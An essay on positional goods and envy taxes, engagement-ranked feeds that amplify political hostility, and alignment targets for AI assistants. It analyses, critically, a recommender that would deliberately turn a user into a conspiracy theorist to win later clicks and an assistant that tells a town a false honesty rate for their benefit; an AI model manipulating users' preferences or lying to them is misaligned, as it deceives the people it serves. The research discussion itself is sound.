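The economist Fred Hirsch wrote in the 1970s about positional goods, such as top jobs, which economic growth can't supply to everyone. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, uses the term for any good whose worth to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have, such as a suit for a job interview. If the other candidates start wearing tailored suits, yours makes a worse impression, though it hasn't changed. Frank calls this loss a positional externality. You may respond by buying a better suit, but once everyone has done so, you have all spent more and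 your chances are the same as before.

### Costs that need no envy

Between 1979 and 1999 the incomes of the top 5 per cent of American households rose by 66 per cent, while those of the bottom fifth fell slightly. Frank believes this made life more expensive for people in the middle. When the rich build bigger houses, the people just below them want bigger houses too, and so on down the scale. The median new house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, although the median family's real income hardly changed.

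A family that doesn't care about the size of its house still suffers when others spend more on theirs, because the better schools are in the districts with more expensive houses. Likewise, a driver who envies nobody has a reason to buy a heavier car when the neighbours do, because being hit by one of the largest vehicles makes death about five times as likely.

As evidence, Frank compares 181 school districts. He measures inequality by dividing the earnings of a family near the top (the 95th percentile) by those of the median family. Each one-point increase in this ratio was associated with an increase of about $38,000 in the median house price, after he controlled for median income, school spending and the number of retired people. But rich buyers can push up prices just by competing for the same land, without changing anyone's idea of an acceptable house. Higher prices also benefit sellers.

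Frank gives hurt feelings much less weight than these costs. He imagines a town where some people would pay $1,000 in total to wear purple shirts and others would pay $2,000 not to see them. He still wouldn't ban the shirts, because the freedom to choose one's clothes has a general value and people may get used to purple. A family choosing between a mortgage it can't afford and a bad school can't adjust in that way. He also suspects that compensating people for envy would encourage them to complain. Much of his case would therefore hold even if the government ignored envy.

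His remedy works like a charge on pollution. In the lecture he recommends higher income tax rates for top earners, and *Keeping up with "The Joneses"* (2022) notes that elsewhere he has proposed a progressive tax on consumption. A household would report its income and savings and pay tax on the difference, at rates that rise with its spending, but people who badly wanted a mansion could still buy one.

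### A race worked through

Suppose everyone has 100 to divide between visible spending x and private spending y. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, builds a model on the same division, and cites research that found cars and clothes among the most visible purchases and insurance and underwear among the least. (He adds that y can also stand for savings or leisure, which is how a tax on all consumption could work.) Each person's utility is

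U = ln x − g × ln(average x) + ln y

with g equal to 1/3. Nobody can change the average alone, so each person maximises ln x + ln(100 − x) and picks an x of 50. But if everyone spends the same, the average equals x, and each person's utility is

(2/3) × ln x + ln(100 − x)

which is highest at 40. If everyone moved from 50 to 40, each would gain about as much as from a 2 per cent rise in income. A person who made the move alone would lose about 2 per cent, so nobody does.

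A 50 per cent tax on visible spending would lead them to choose that allocation, provided the government shared out the revenue equally. Each person would get back 20, pay 60 for visible goods worth 40 before tax, and have 60 left for private ones. For other values of g, the right rate is g/(1 − g). *Keeping up with "The Joneses"* argues that such taxes can sometimes raise welfare even if the government wastes the revenue. In this example, that could happen only if g were above 1.

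Now suppose the planner thinks that envy shouldn't count. It could delete the term for average x, which leaves ln x + ln y. That is highest at an x of 50, so there would be nothing to correct and no tax. But the original formula can also be written as

U = (1 − g) × ln x + g × ln(x / average x) + ln y

A planner who started from this version would naturally read the middle term as the concern with status. Deleting it leaves (2/3) × ln x + ln y, which is highest at 40. This planner would set the same 50 per cent tax as one who counted envy in full.

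The two planners disagree about what people get from their own cars. One thinks the benefit is all comfort and transport, while the other thinks a third of it is the pleasure of having a better car than other people. Someone who thought interview suits were only useful for impressing people could count all of ln x as status, and would aim for no spending on suits.

People's choices can't settle this, because both versions of the formula give the same number for any given outcome. An observer couldn't even infer g from what people buy, since everyone spends 50 whatever g is. Choices between whole societies, like those in the Harvard survey, could reveal g but not how much of ln x is status. To separate status from the rest of ln x, an observer needs an assumption, for example that status is whatever people would stop paying for if nobody could see it. On that assumption, it would help to know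 whether people would still spend 50 on a car that nobody else would ever see.

### Where the two governments agree

Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Paternalism against Veblen*, compare the income taxes that two kinds of government would choose. A welfarist government counts everything its citizens care about, while a paternalist one gives no weight to their concern with relative consumption. The welfarist government usually raises marginal tax rates to make people pay for the positional externalities they cause. The paternalist government doesn't count those externalities, yet its rules for setting marginal rates are often very similar and in several cases identical. In numerical simulations, tax levels and overall redistribution were also often similar.

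In a 2014 version of the paper, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman describe two situations in which the formulas are identical. In one, people compare themselves with the average and all care equally about the comparison. In the other, they compare themselves only with people of their own type. Both results assume the ideal "first-best" case, where the government can tax people according to their ability to earn. A real government can observe only what people earn, so it must allow for the possibility that able people may work less to avoid tax. Some differences between the two policies remain in that case.

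The spending example helps explain the agreement. The welfarist government taxes visible spending because of the damage it does to others, and the paternalist one taxes it because people do it partly for a reason the government rejects. If everyone has the same g, the damage and the rejected motive are equally large. To see how they can differ, suppose half the population has a g of zero and the other half a g of 2/3, so that the average is still 1/3.

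| Government | Whom people compare themselves with | Tax if g = 0 | Tax if g = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the concern | Everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Counts the concern | Their own half | 0% | 200% |
| Deletes the relative term | Either | 0% | 200% |

When people compare themselves with everyone, a new car bothers the envious half equally whoever drives it, so the welfarist government taxes all drivers alike, while the paternalist one taxes only those who wanted to show off. The surveys suggest that people do differ this much. But no tax office can measure envy, and if each government has to set a single rate, both again choose 50 per cent, because everyone then faces the same prices and spends the same amount, and only the average g matters.

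The two governments disagree more if people compare themselves only with those who are richer. The richest person then harms everyone else but envies no one. Hopkins compares her to a factory that pollutes a river but is unharmed because everyone affected lives downstream. The government that counts envy would tax her, leaving her worse off than before. The government that only wants to stop people from spending for status would have no reason to tax her, and would put the heaviest tax on the poorest person, who compares himself with the most people.

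Ignoring the warm glow people get from giving can also leave a policy much the same. *Charity, Status, and Optimal Taxation* (Aronsson, Johansson-Stenman and Wendner, 2021) studies donations to a public good such as research. It finds that the government should subsidise donations so heavily that it needn't fund the good itself, whether or not it counts the warm glow. This assumes that giving has no transaction costs, and that working more or less doesn't change how people trade off consumption, giving and the public good. If the government counts the warm glow, donations are better than public funding because donors enjoy them, and the subsidy rate is the same for everyone. If it doesn't, subsidising high earners' donations is still an efficient way to redistribute, but the rate varies with income.

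An assistant that works for one person can't rely on this kind of agreement. If it deletes the relative term and persuades its user to spend 40 while everyone else spends 50, the user loses about 2 per cent by their own standards. The same advice would help everyone if everyone took it. In the example, people who follow it are better off than when nobody does only if at least 58 per cent of people follow it, and even then each of them would gain by going back to 50. A tax authority may be able to leave open whether concern with status is a value or an error, but Mara's assistant has to decide before it can tell her what to spend.

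### Does the public want envy to count?

Weinzierl (2016), in *A Welfarist Role for Nonwelfarist Rules*, put the question to about 750 Americans in an online survey. In the main version, respondents compared two situations:

| | Situation 1: money | Situation 1: well-being | Situation 2: money | Situation 2: well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person F | 5,000 | 120 | 6,000 | 110 |
| Person G | 10,000 | 160 | 16,000 | 166 |

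Both people have more money in Situation 2, but F feels worse because G is now so far ahead, and total well-being is 4 points lower. Still, 54 per cent of respondents preferred Situation 2. When respondents were told explicitly that F envied G, the figure was 63 per cent, though this increase was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level.

Weinzierl (2018), in *Welfarism's Envy Problem Extends to Popular Judgments*, describes a majority as sceptical of redistribution based on envy. That majority was 54 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from half because only about a hundred people answered each of the survey's seven versions. The answers also depended on the framing. When Situation 1 was the starting point, only 41 per cent approved a policy that would bring about Situation 2.

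Many respondents did give envy some weight. In one version, 70 per cent preferred Situation 2 when they saw only the sums of money, but 56 per cent did after they saw the effects on well-being. In another version, F still lost well-being but G gained more than F lost, and 73 per cent preferred Situation 2. If people had ignored F's unhappiness entirely, these changes shouldn't have affected their answers.

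Weinzierl thinks it can be wise to reject envy even if well-being is all that matters. Nobody can foresee every effect of a policy, and a traditional rule may reflect effects that a calculation of well-being leaves out. For instance, a society that treats envy as legitimate might have less trust between people a generation later. Weinzierl offers this as an illustration, without evidence that it happens. Even Kaplow, who objects in principle to leaving preferences out of the calculation, accepts that ignoring envy may be good policy.

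The survey doesn't show how people would judge the harms that worry Frank. As Weinzierl acknowledges, the formula behind the well-being scores could equally represent harms from low status that involve no envy. For example, F might be worse off because G has outbid F for a house near a good school. Respondents given that explanation might well have been more willing to help F than those told that F was envious.

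### How large is the externality?

The case for a tax also depends on how much harm visible spending does, which nobody has established. The earlier surveys measured the weight people put on others' income, not on others' visible spending. If the two weights were equal, the formula g/(1 − g) would give a tax of 82 per cent for the Costa Rican average of 0.45, a tax of 15 per cent for the British average of 0.13, and a subsidy of 6 per cent for the American average of −0.06.

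The form of positional concern matters as well as its strength. Hopkins explains that in models where people care only about their rank, changes at the top of the income scale can't affect how the poor and the middle class behave, and greater inequality generally reduces visible spending. That contradicts Frank's account of the housing market. In Hopkins's own model, people care how far they are from others, and higher incomes at the top can lead the middle class to spend more and be worse off. Hopkins cites studies in which spending by the rich did affect everyone else's, which favours Frank's account. A tax could still disappoint if people found something else to compete over. According to Weinzierl, the philosopher Robert Nozick believed that removing income differences would only intensify envy about other things.

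In the spending example, if g is 1/3 and the government does nothing, everyone forgoes a gain worth 2 per cent of income. If g is zero and it imposes the 50 per cent tax, everyone loses about the same amount. A 20 per cent tax would be much safer. Before the cost of collecting it, everyone would gain about 1.4 per cent if g is 1/3 and lose only about 0.4 per cent if g is zero.

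## A social media feed that learned hostility between political groups

Economists openly debate whether a tax should count envy. The engineers who ranked posts on Twitter (now X) made a similar choice about political hostility without having to discuss it, because their system learned from whatever users did. In April 2023, it ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of response, such as sharing a post, replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. In effect, the system treated each response as a sign that the user wanted to see the post.

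*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) tested whether users would agree. It compared the ranking's selections, which reflect users' revealed preferences, with the same users' stated preferences.

### Two feeds for each reader

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts each user followed, which is roughly what Twitter showed people who switched the ranking off. Users had chosen those accounts, so comparing the two sets shows what the ranking added to their own choices. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether each was political, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side, how it made them feel about the left and the right,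 and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The ranked feed contained more hostility, by 0.24 standard deviations, and its posts made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. An earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the figures for political posts as percentages:

| Share of political posts that | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Were hostile to the side opposing the author's | 37% | 44% |
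| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Made the reader feel worse about the other side | 34% | 38% |
| The reader wanted | 60% | 56% |
| The reader did not want | 16% | 22% |

Users liked the ranked feed as a whole very slightly better than the chronological one, but they liked its political posts less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking on. A learner given only data on behaviour would infer that the ranking served users better, but users said the opposite about political posts. The disagreement is modest, since they still wanted more than half of the political posts the ranking chose.

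Some of the difference may not come from learning. Elon Musk's account appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. The newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had added code to boost his posts, which Musk denied.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same twenty or so posts. A post scored 1 if the user wanted posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the feed, with ties broken at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

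Nearly all of that improvement came from showing readers fewer posts by the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents made up 34 per cent of political posts in Twitter's feed and 33 per cent in the feed based on what readers said they wanted. Readers' feelings about the other side did not improve significantly. The researchers caution that they had few posts to choose from, and that Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if more were available.

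Another version of the feed took half a point off any hostile post. A hostile post that the user wanted still scored 0.5, ahead of anything the user was indifferent to, so the penalty only changed the order of posts that had received the same answer. Attacks on the user's opponents fell to 17 per cent of political posts, and users' satisfaction, measured by their own answers, did not fall. The feed could replace hostile posts with others that users wanted because they wanted about 64 per cent of all posts, or nearly 13 candidates for ten places.

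The result may look better than it is, because a three-point scale doesn't show how strongly people feel. A user who loves attacks on the other party and mildly enjoys pictures of cats says yes to both, so replacing the attacks with cats disappoints him without changing his score. The researchers, not the users, also chose to use hostility to break ties.

### When an angry reply counts as interest

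Replies may explain part of the gap between what people do and what they say they want. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in each post, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for the values that the ranking promoted.

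The posts that people marked as favourites or reposted also fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with people's values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.07. People often reply to argue, yet the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted favourite, according to code that Twitter published in 2023.

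Suppose a user has a 5 per cent chance of marking a friend's holiday photo as a favourite and a 1 per cent chance of replying angrily to a political insult. If a favourite has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, the photo scores 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the insult scores 0.01 × 27 = 0.27. The feed ranks the insult first, although she is five times as likely to respond to the photo. If she does reply, the system treats her reply as further evidence that she wants to see insults.

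The Twitter audit offers weak evidence of the same thing. The ranking doubled the right-leaning share of the political posts that left-leaning users saw, from 8 to 16 per cent. But Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test. Their data on what participants did covers 961 responses from 149 people, and fewer than 7 per cent of the responses were replies. The mismatch also appeared mainly among Democrats. Among Republicans, the correlation was close to zero, and it was slightly positive in a replication.

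### What hostile posts do to the reader

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed what people saw on X and measured how they felt afterwards. The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. A browser extension then pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds. One of the researchers told Northeastern University that they had removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship.

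A language model checked political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, social distrust and support for political violence, and flagged posts that had at least four.

In an earlier version of the paper (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-run rise in partisan dislike in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that nearly reach zero. The two effects were about the same size although one group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts and the other only 23 per cent more, so the data don't show how feelings depend on the number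 of posts. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

A longer trial found smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Its index of polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect on polarization. All of these trials changed what some people read without changing what everyone else wrote, so they could not detect whether people learn to write more insults when a ranking rewards them.

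### A preference the system helped to make

Suppose Tomas joins X with no strong views about the other party. The ranking shows him posts by that party's angriest supporters, and he comes to dislike them and starts replying. The system then records a taste for such posts, which it helped create. He also seldom sees the party's milder supporters, just as he never finds out which of the strangers he turned away would have repaid him.

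More accurate predictions wouldn't solve this. If a month of hostile posts raises Tomas's chance of responding to the next one from 5 to 6 per cent, a perfectly accurate system will predict 6 per cent. That figure is correct for Tomas as he is now, but it isn't independent evidence of what he wanted from the feed, because the feed helped produce it.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts can make people feel colder toward the opposing party, but participants who saw more of these posts did not respond to posts significantly more often. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, which casts doubt on the view that X learned hostility from its users' clicks. Political posts did draw more engagement than other posts, so a feed might pick up hostility just by promoting politics. That can't explain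 the Twitter audit, where both feeds contained about the same amount of politics and the ranked one was still more hostile. The studies took place more than a year apart and defined hostility differently, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

### Which Bob should the feed serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences a system can change. The model has a separate reward function for each state of mind a person could be in, and a rule for how the system's actions move the person between states.

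In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and scores the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further showing at 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views. Suppose that showing him nothing scores zero, and that the system runs for ten days:

| Whose scores count | Conspiracies every day | No conspiracies |
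|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

A system that learns to maximise clicks over a long period comes close to the first row, because each click reflects the person's preferences that day. It will convert Bob, since one bad day leads to nine good ones. A system that optimises only one day ahead would not convert him, but short-sighted systems have other faults, such as favouring clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later.

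If Bob was a conspiracy theorist at the start, a system that keeps serving that version of him would keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back in if he lost interest. Many people already have suspicions when they join a platform, and a feed that followed this rule would preserve those suspicions.

Designers could instead try to serve the preferences that Bob would have had without the system. For a social media user, the chronological feed seems a natural guide to those preferences, although over time a ranking also shapes that feed by influencing which accounts people decide to follow, as Milli and colleagues point out.

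The most cautious rule allows the system to act only in ways that every possible Bob would find at least as good as inaction. The two Bobs disagree about conspiracies, so under this rule the system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each one either permits influence that people may well object to or is too cautious to be very useful.

They argue that the mathematics can't settle the choice, because the right answer can be the opposite in a different story with the same numbers. A boy might hate the idea of piano lessons, love them once they begin, and lose interest whenever they stop. His scores could match Bob's, yet many people would want the lessons to continue. Unlike the observer in the impossibility theorem, the designer here knows everything Bob wants in each state of mind and how he moves between those states, but still has to judge which changes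 in him are acceptable.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would make that judgement the main task. They propose assessing an AI system by how it changes people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the changes are well supported by evidence. A feed that made Bob happy by showing him false conspiracy theories would fail the evidence standard. Somebody has to choose these standards, as the developers of AI assistants do when they write down how an assistant should behave.

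### Hostility that people stand by

Some participants in the Twitter audit may have said they didn't want angry posts because that answer made them look better. But that can't fully explain their answers, since they were willing to ask for posts that attacked the other party.

Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw of their own racial or religious group. But on Twitter, the same approach showed people more of their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that party loyalty may be more deliberate than other kinds of group loyalty. Flattery may also help explain the difference, since party loyalty may be easier to admit to a researcher.

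Some of the hostility may be justified. The audit measured whether a post expressed "anger, frustration, or hostility" towards a person or group. A tenant's furious post about a senator who voted to end her rent support would count, and so would a post calling all his voters vermin. If a platform demoted both, fewer people would see the tenant's complaint. The rule in the experiment on X, which required a post to have four out of eight features, probably wouldn't apply to her post.

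The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings, because people seem to respond to some hostile posts they would rather not see and knowingly want others. If a platform treats every response as a value, its users get more political posts they don't want and think a little worse of their fellow citizens. Some of the harm falls on those citizens, even if they have never used the platform. If the platform treats all hostility as an error, it overrides many users' considered wishes and has to decide whose anger is legitimate.

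Demoting hostile posts may cost platforms little revenue. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant drop in engagement. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, although they also reported more bad experiences on social media. A platform could start by no longer treating an angry reply as a sign that the user wants similar posts. It could do this without judging whether the anger was justified.

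## Training AI assistants to a standard instead of to what people prefer

A platform that stops counting angry replies as interest still defines a good feed by what users want. Kazeev and Phan argue that developers of AI assistants should instead start from a "floor", a standard that an assistant has to meet whatever people prefer.

The minimum standard has four parts. Competence, the goal, means solving the problem the user actually has. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the assistant may do so. Each part can be checked against something besides people's approval. Evaluators can judge competence by results, accuracy by how well forecasts turn out, and honesty by whether the assistant's stated confidence matches the model's internal probabilities. Lawfulness here means supporting rules that apply predictably and equally to everyone. The assistant can't give up even a little honesty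 for a better result, and it declines if it can't solve the problem within these limits.

Kazeev and Phan don't trust ratings because people reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when a correction threatens their status or beliefs. An assistant trained on Tomas's ratings would probably learn to agree with him that half of all strangers cheat.

The floor also rules out lies that help people. In the town where 60 per cent of people swapped goods honestly, honesty was worthwhile only if the share was above 62.5 per cent. An assistant that told everyone the figure was 65 would make the whole town honest and double what each person could otherwise expect to get. A system graded only on results would learn to tell that lie. Kazeev and Phan regard it as the mirror image of flattery, because it deceives people for their benefit rather than for their approval. Their assistant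 could still ask people to switch to honesty together, as long as it told them the truth about who had agreed.

### Distrust that is rational and does damage

The loop that Kazeev and Phan describe between low trust and bad institutions also involves zero-sum thinking, which can be accurate where a small elite takes most of what others produce. The loop is hard to break because if everyone believes the system is rigged, nobody starts a business that depends on strangers' trust. If someone tries anyway and fails because nobody will deal with her, her neighbours take her failure as proof that they were right. New laws often change little, because people keep their old expectations. Kazeev and Phan cite the mistrust that Nunn and Wantchekon traced to the slave trades as evidence that such attitudes can outlast their causes.

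They support the argument with surveys about *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get things done. In the World Values Survey, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job this way was extremely widespread or quite common. Fewer than half in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable. In a 2019 survey by Transparency International, 54 per cent of people in Lebanon, 39 per cent in Palestine and 25 per cent in Jordan had used connections to get public services. Europeans gave similar answers in 2023, when 68 per cent agreed that bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, and 53 per cent agreed that political connections are the only way to succeed in business.

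Most of the Middle Eastern figures that Kazeev and Phan present as majority values measure beliefs or behaviour. Saying that connections are common is a belief, probably a true one, and using them is a behaviour. Only the bribery question measures approval, and even someone who would excuse a bribe only in a rare emergency couldn't answer "never". The figures better fit their other claim, that people adapt to institutions they would like to escape. A system that learned from what these people do might record a preference for using connections in someone who hates needing them.

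Kazeev and Phan expect an assistant held to the floor to weaken corrupt institutions, which depend on secrecy, false information and rules that apply only to some. Accuracy won't always have that effect. If an assistant told everyone in the town of swappers the true figure of 60 per cent, each of them would do better by cheating. Any weakening would have to come from the assistant's lawfulness. In that example, honesty becomes the better choice at 60 per cent if the payoff from cheating falls by just over 0.2. An assistant that refused to help cheats might lower it that much, but not if they could easily switch to one that didn't refuse.

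### How to get hired at the tax office

Suppose that Lena, a graduate in a low-trust country whose uncle knows the deputy director of the tax office, asks an assistant how to get a job there. A hundred people are applying for ten posts. Thirty of them have a contact inside, and eight of the ten posts usually go to people in that group. An applicant with a contact has about a 27 per cent chance, and one without has about 3 per cent.

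An assistant that follows local preferences treats contacting the uncle as the obvious first step. It drafts a message to him and suggests a gift for the deputy director. This multiplies Lena's chances by about nine. But if the same assistant finds a contact for all hundred applicants, each has a 10 per cent chance, the same as if nobody had used one, and each owes somebody a favour.

An assistant held to the minimum standard tells Lena plainly how people get these jobs. It helps her prepare for the entrance exam, ask a former employer for a reference, and look for employers who hire on merit. It won't help her with the gift or with asking the deputy director to bend the rules. This puts Lena at a disadvantage, since her chance of getting a job stays at 3 per cent while her rivals use family connections.

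Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have assistants follow standards that the people affected have negotiated, or would agree to if they could bargain fairly. A demanding version of this view requires a standard that nobody could reasonably reject. The people affected include the other applicants and the taxpayers. The seventy applicants without a contact would object to the deputy director's favours but probably not to references. A rule against such favours would reduce the chances of the thirty with a contact from 27 to 10 per cent, but wanting to keep an unfair advantage is a poor reason to reject it. Lena has a better reason if the rule binds only her assistant, and she could fairly ask for one that binds everybody's.

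| Lena wants the assistant to | Follows local preferences | Held to the floor | Follows norms people could agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how people really get hired | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help her ask for a reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help her ask the deputy director for a favour | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Choose a gift for him | Yes | No | No |
| Help her pay a clerk who is withholding her exam certificate | Yes | No | Perhaps |

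In the last row, Lena has passed the exam and is legally entitled to the certificate. The floor rules out helping with any bribe. The other applicants lose nothing when she gets a certificate she has earned, so they might excuse the bribe, unless they thought it would encourage the clerk to demand one from the next person too.

Kazeev and Phan worry that negotiators who accept corruption will approve it in their agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require the agreement to be fair and impartial, which would exclude a deal among the thirty at the expense of the seventy. It is less clear what would exclude a deal in a town where everyone gets favors from an uncle and approves of the arrangement.

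### Suspicion and standing under the floor

Kazeev and Phan allow for disagreement about values above a minimum standard. They treat a dispute as a legitimate tradeoff if no external benchmark shows that one side is right, and if an assistant could serve either side while staying accurate, competent, honest and lawful. Their examples include individualism against collectivism, and economic growth against conservation. They don't apply this test to distrust or positional concern, so the results given here for those two are inferred from their text.

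Tomas's belief that half of all strangers cheat fails the test because repayment records in his town show that one in ten do. His dislike of betrayal passes because no record could show it to be wrong. Mara's wish to rank above her colleagues passes for the same reason, so an assistant would be free to help her pursue it.

Kazeev and Phan judge competence by results, but they let the user's goal determine which results count. If Mara wants rank, competent advice is to take the job paying 70,000, and if she doesn't, it is to take the one paying 80,000. The floor doesn't establish which she wants, so the assistant still has to find that out, which was most of its original problem.

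They might not accept all status-seeking. They complain elsewhere in the paper that people pursue income and status beyond the point where these reliably make them better off. If Mara wants rank because she predicts it will make her happy, an assistant could tell her how such predictions tend to turn out. If she wants rank whether or not it makes her happy, the assistant has no error to correct.

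The floor also has no counterpart to Russell's filter for envy and malice. When Mara enjoys her colleagues' low pay, she says nothing false and breaks no law, so the floor gives an assistant no reason to ignore her enjoyment. Kazeev and Phan mention that separate limits on lawful but harmful outputs would remain, but somebody would have to decide whether those limits cover spite.

The test may admit more views than they want. They list views about gender roles among the values an assistant should not absorb from a population, and say that such views have no external benchmark. But lacking a benchmark is the first condition for counting as a legitimate tradeoff. To exclude these views, they have to show that serving them breaks some part of the floor. They can show this for bribery, but it is harder to show for the view that wives should stay at home, at least when the wife shares it. If they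 exclude that view for some other reason, the same reason might also exclude Mara's wish for standing.

### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a target. Kazeev and Phan summarise it as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. More knowledge would correct Tomas's estimate of strangers. Whether Mara would still want rank depends on what "more rational" means.

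If Hume was right that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim, her wish could survive both. Gabriel contrasts this with a view he finds in Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen, that a rational person must also choose aims worth having. On that view, someone who willingly devotes their life to counting blades of grass is irrational, because the aim is worthless. Being ahead of others for its own sake might be a worthless aim too. Gabriel notes, however, that even philosophers who accept this view disagree about which aims rationality requires.

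"United" may matter more than "rational" here. In the visible spending example, everyone spent 50 on things like cars, although they would all have been better off spending 40. People who understood this and could act together would agree to spend less. Extrapolation could therefore end the spending race even if people cared about status as much as ever.

Kazeev and Phan object that extrapolated volition is still a kind of wanting, so nobody can check an assistant against it without first working out what an idealised humanity would want. They also point out that if idealised people approved of kindly lies, the system would tell such lies. They defend the floor as a set of means that almost any goal requires, including accurate beliefs and predictable rules. Lena is a counterexample for rules, because predictable hiring helps the applicants as a group but an exception would help her most.

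### Looking for the value behind a preference

In December 2025 Edelman and colleagues proposed "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value in the way that grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without dictating what anyone says. They describe four kinds of restriction:

- A value must be part of living well and not merely a means to something else, which excludes acquiring wealth.
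- It must have a basis in real life, for example because people accept it as a justification for what they do.
- It must be fit for some basic purpose. Honesty qualifies because it proves useful to many people in many situations.
- It must improve on the value it replaces, for example by correcting an oversight.

Their main example is a study by Klingefjord and colleagues of how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some who first wanted to quote the Bible at her came to care whether she could talk to trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent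 thought the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

An interview like this could help Mara. If she wants rank to protect her from layoffs, the first restriction excludes rank because it is only a means, and the interviewer can ask about security instead. Or she may find that she cares about respect for good work, which everyone on a team can have. Tomas might replace "never trust a stranger" with "rely on people who have shown they keep their word", a rule that would have protected him from the swindler and still lets him lend.

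But the interviewer might also talk Mara into a more presentable value than the one she acts on. Edelman and colleagues warn that long conversations with an AI system make it hard to tell people's own preferences from suggestions they accepted. They raise this against methods that record values as plain text, but their interviews carry the same risk. The 89 per cent shows that people accepted the procedure, which is valuable when they disagree about abortion, but it isn't evidence that the winning values were wiser. If Mara still wants to be ahead after the interview, someone has to decide whether being ahead can be part of living well. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical.

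### Whose standard is it?

Researchers on pluralistic alignment want AI systems to reflect the fact that people disagree. Kazeev and Phan describe three versions, taken from a 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues. Suppose a user asks whether strangers can be trusted, in a country where 70 per cent of people would say no. The first kind of assistant sets out the range of reasonable views. The second says no 70 per cent of the time. The third can adopt a particular community's outlook when asked.

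Kazeev and Phan welcome the first version for questions above the floor, but object to using the second to reproduce a population's prejudices. They write that giving every group its own view of outsiders "gives bias a menu" rather than abolishing it. They acknowledge that leading pluralists also want to exclude hateful or dangerous answers, so the two camps disagree mainly about whether such limits come first or are exceptions to a general policy of representing people.

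Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend pluralism partly on political grounds. They doubt that any developer with a realistic chance of building a very powerful system has an incentive to make it serve everyone impartially, and they expect an attempt to end in a "tyranny of creator values." They are objecting to a single system that adds up all of humanity's preferences, but the worry also applies to a single floor, since somebody has to write it. They would let people run assistants with different values where the effects on others are small, and negotiate common rules where the effects are large. Mara's job search mostly has small effects on others, while Lena's favour has large ones.

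The democratic objection is that ratings at least let ordinary people take part, whereas experts would write the floor. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that "aggregate preferences" in practice means the preferences of whichever raters the developers' budgets covered. They would publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it. Their reply is convincing about ratings but does less to show that the floor is democratic, because people who can challenge a rule may have no say in whether it changes.

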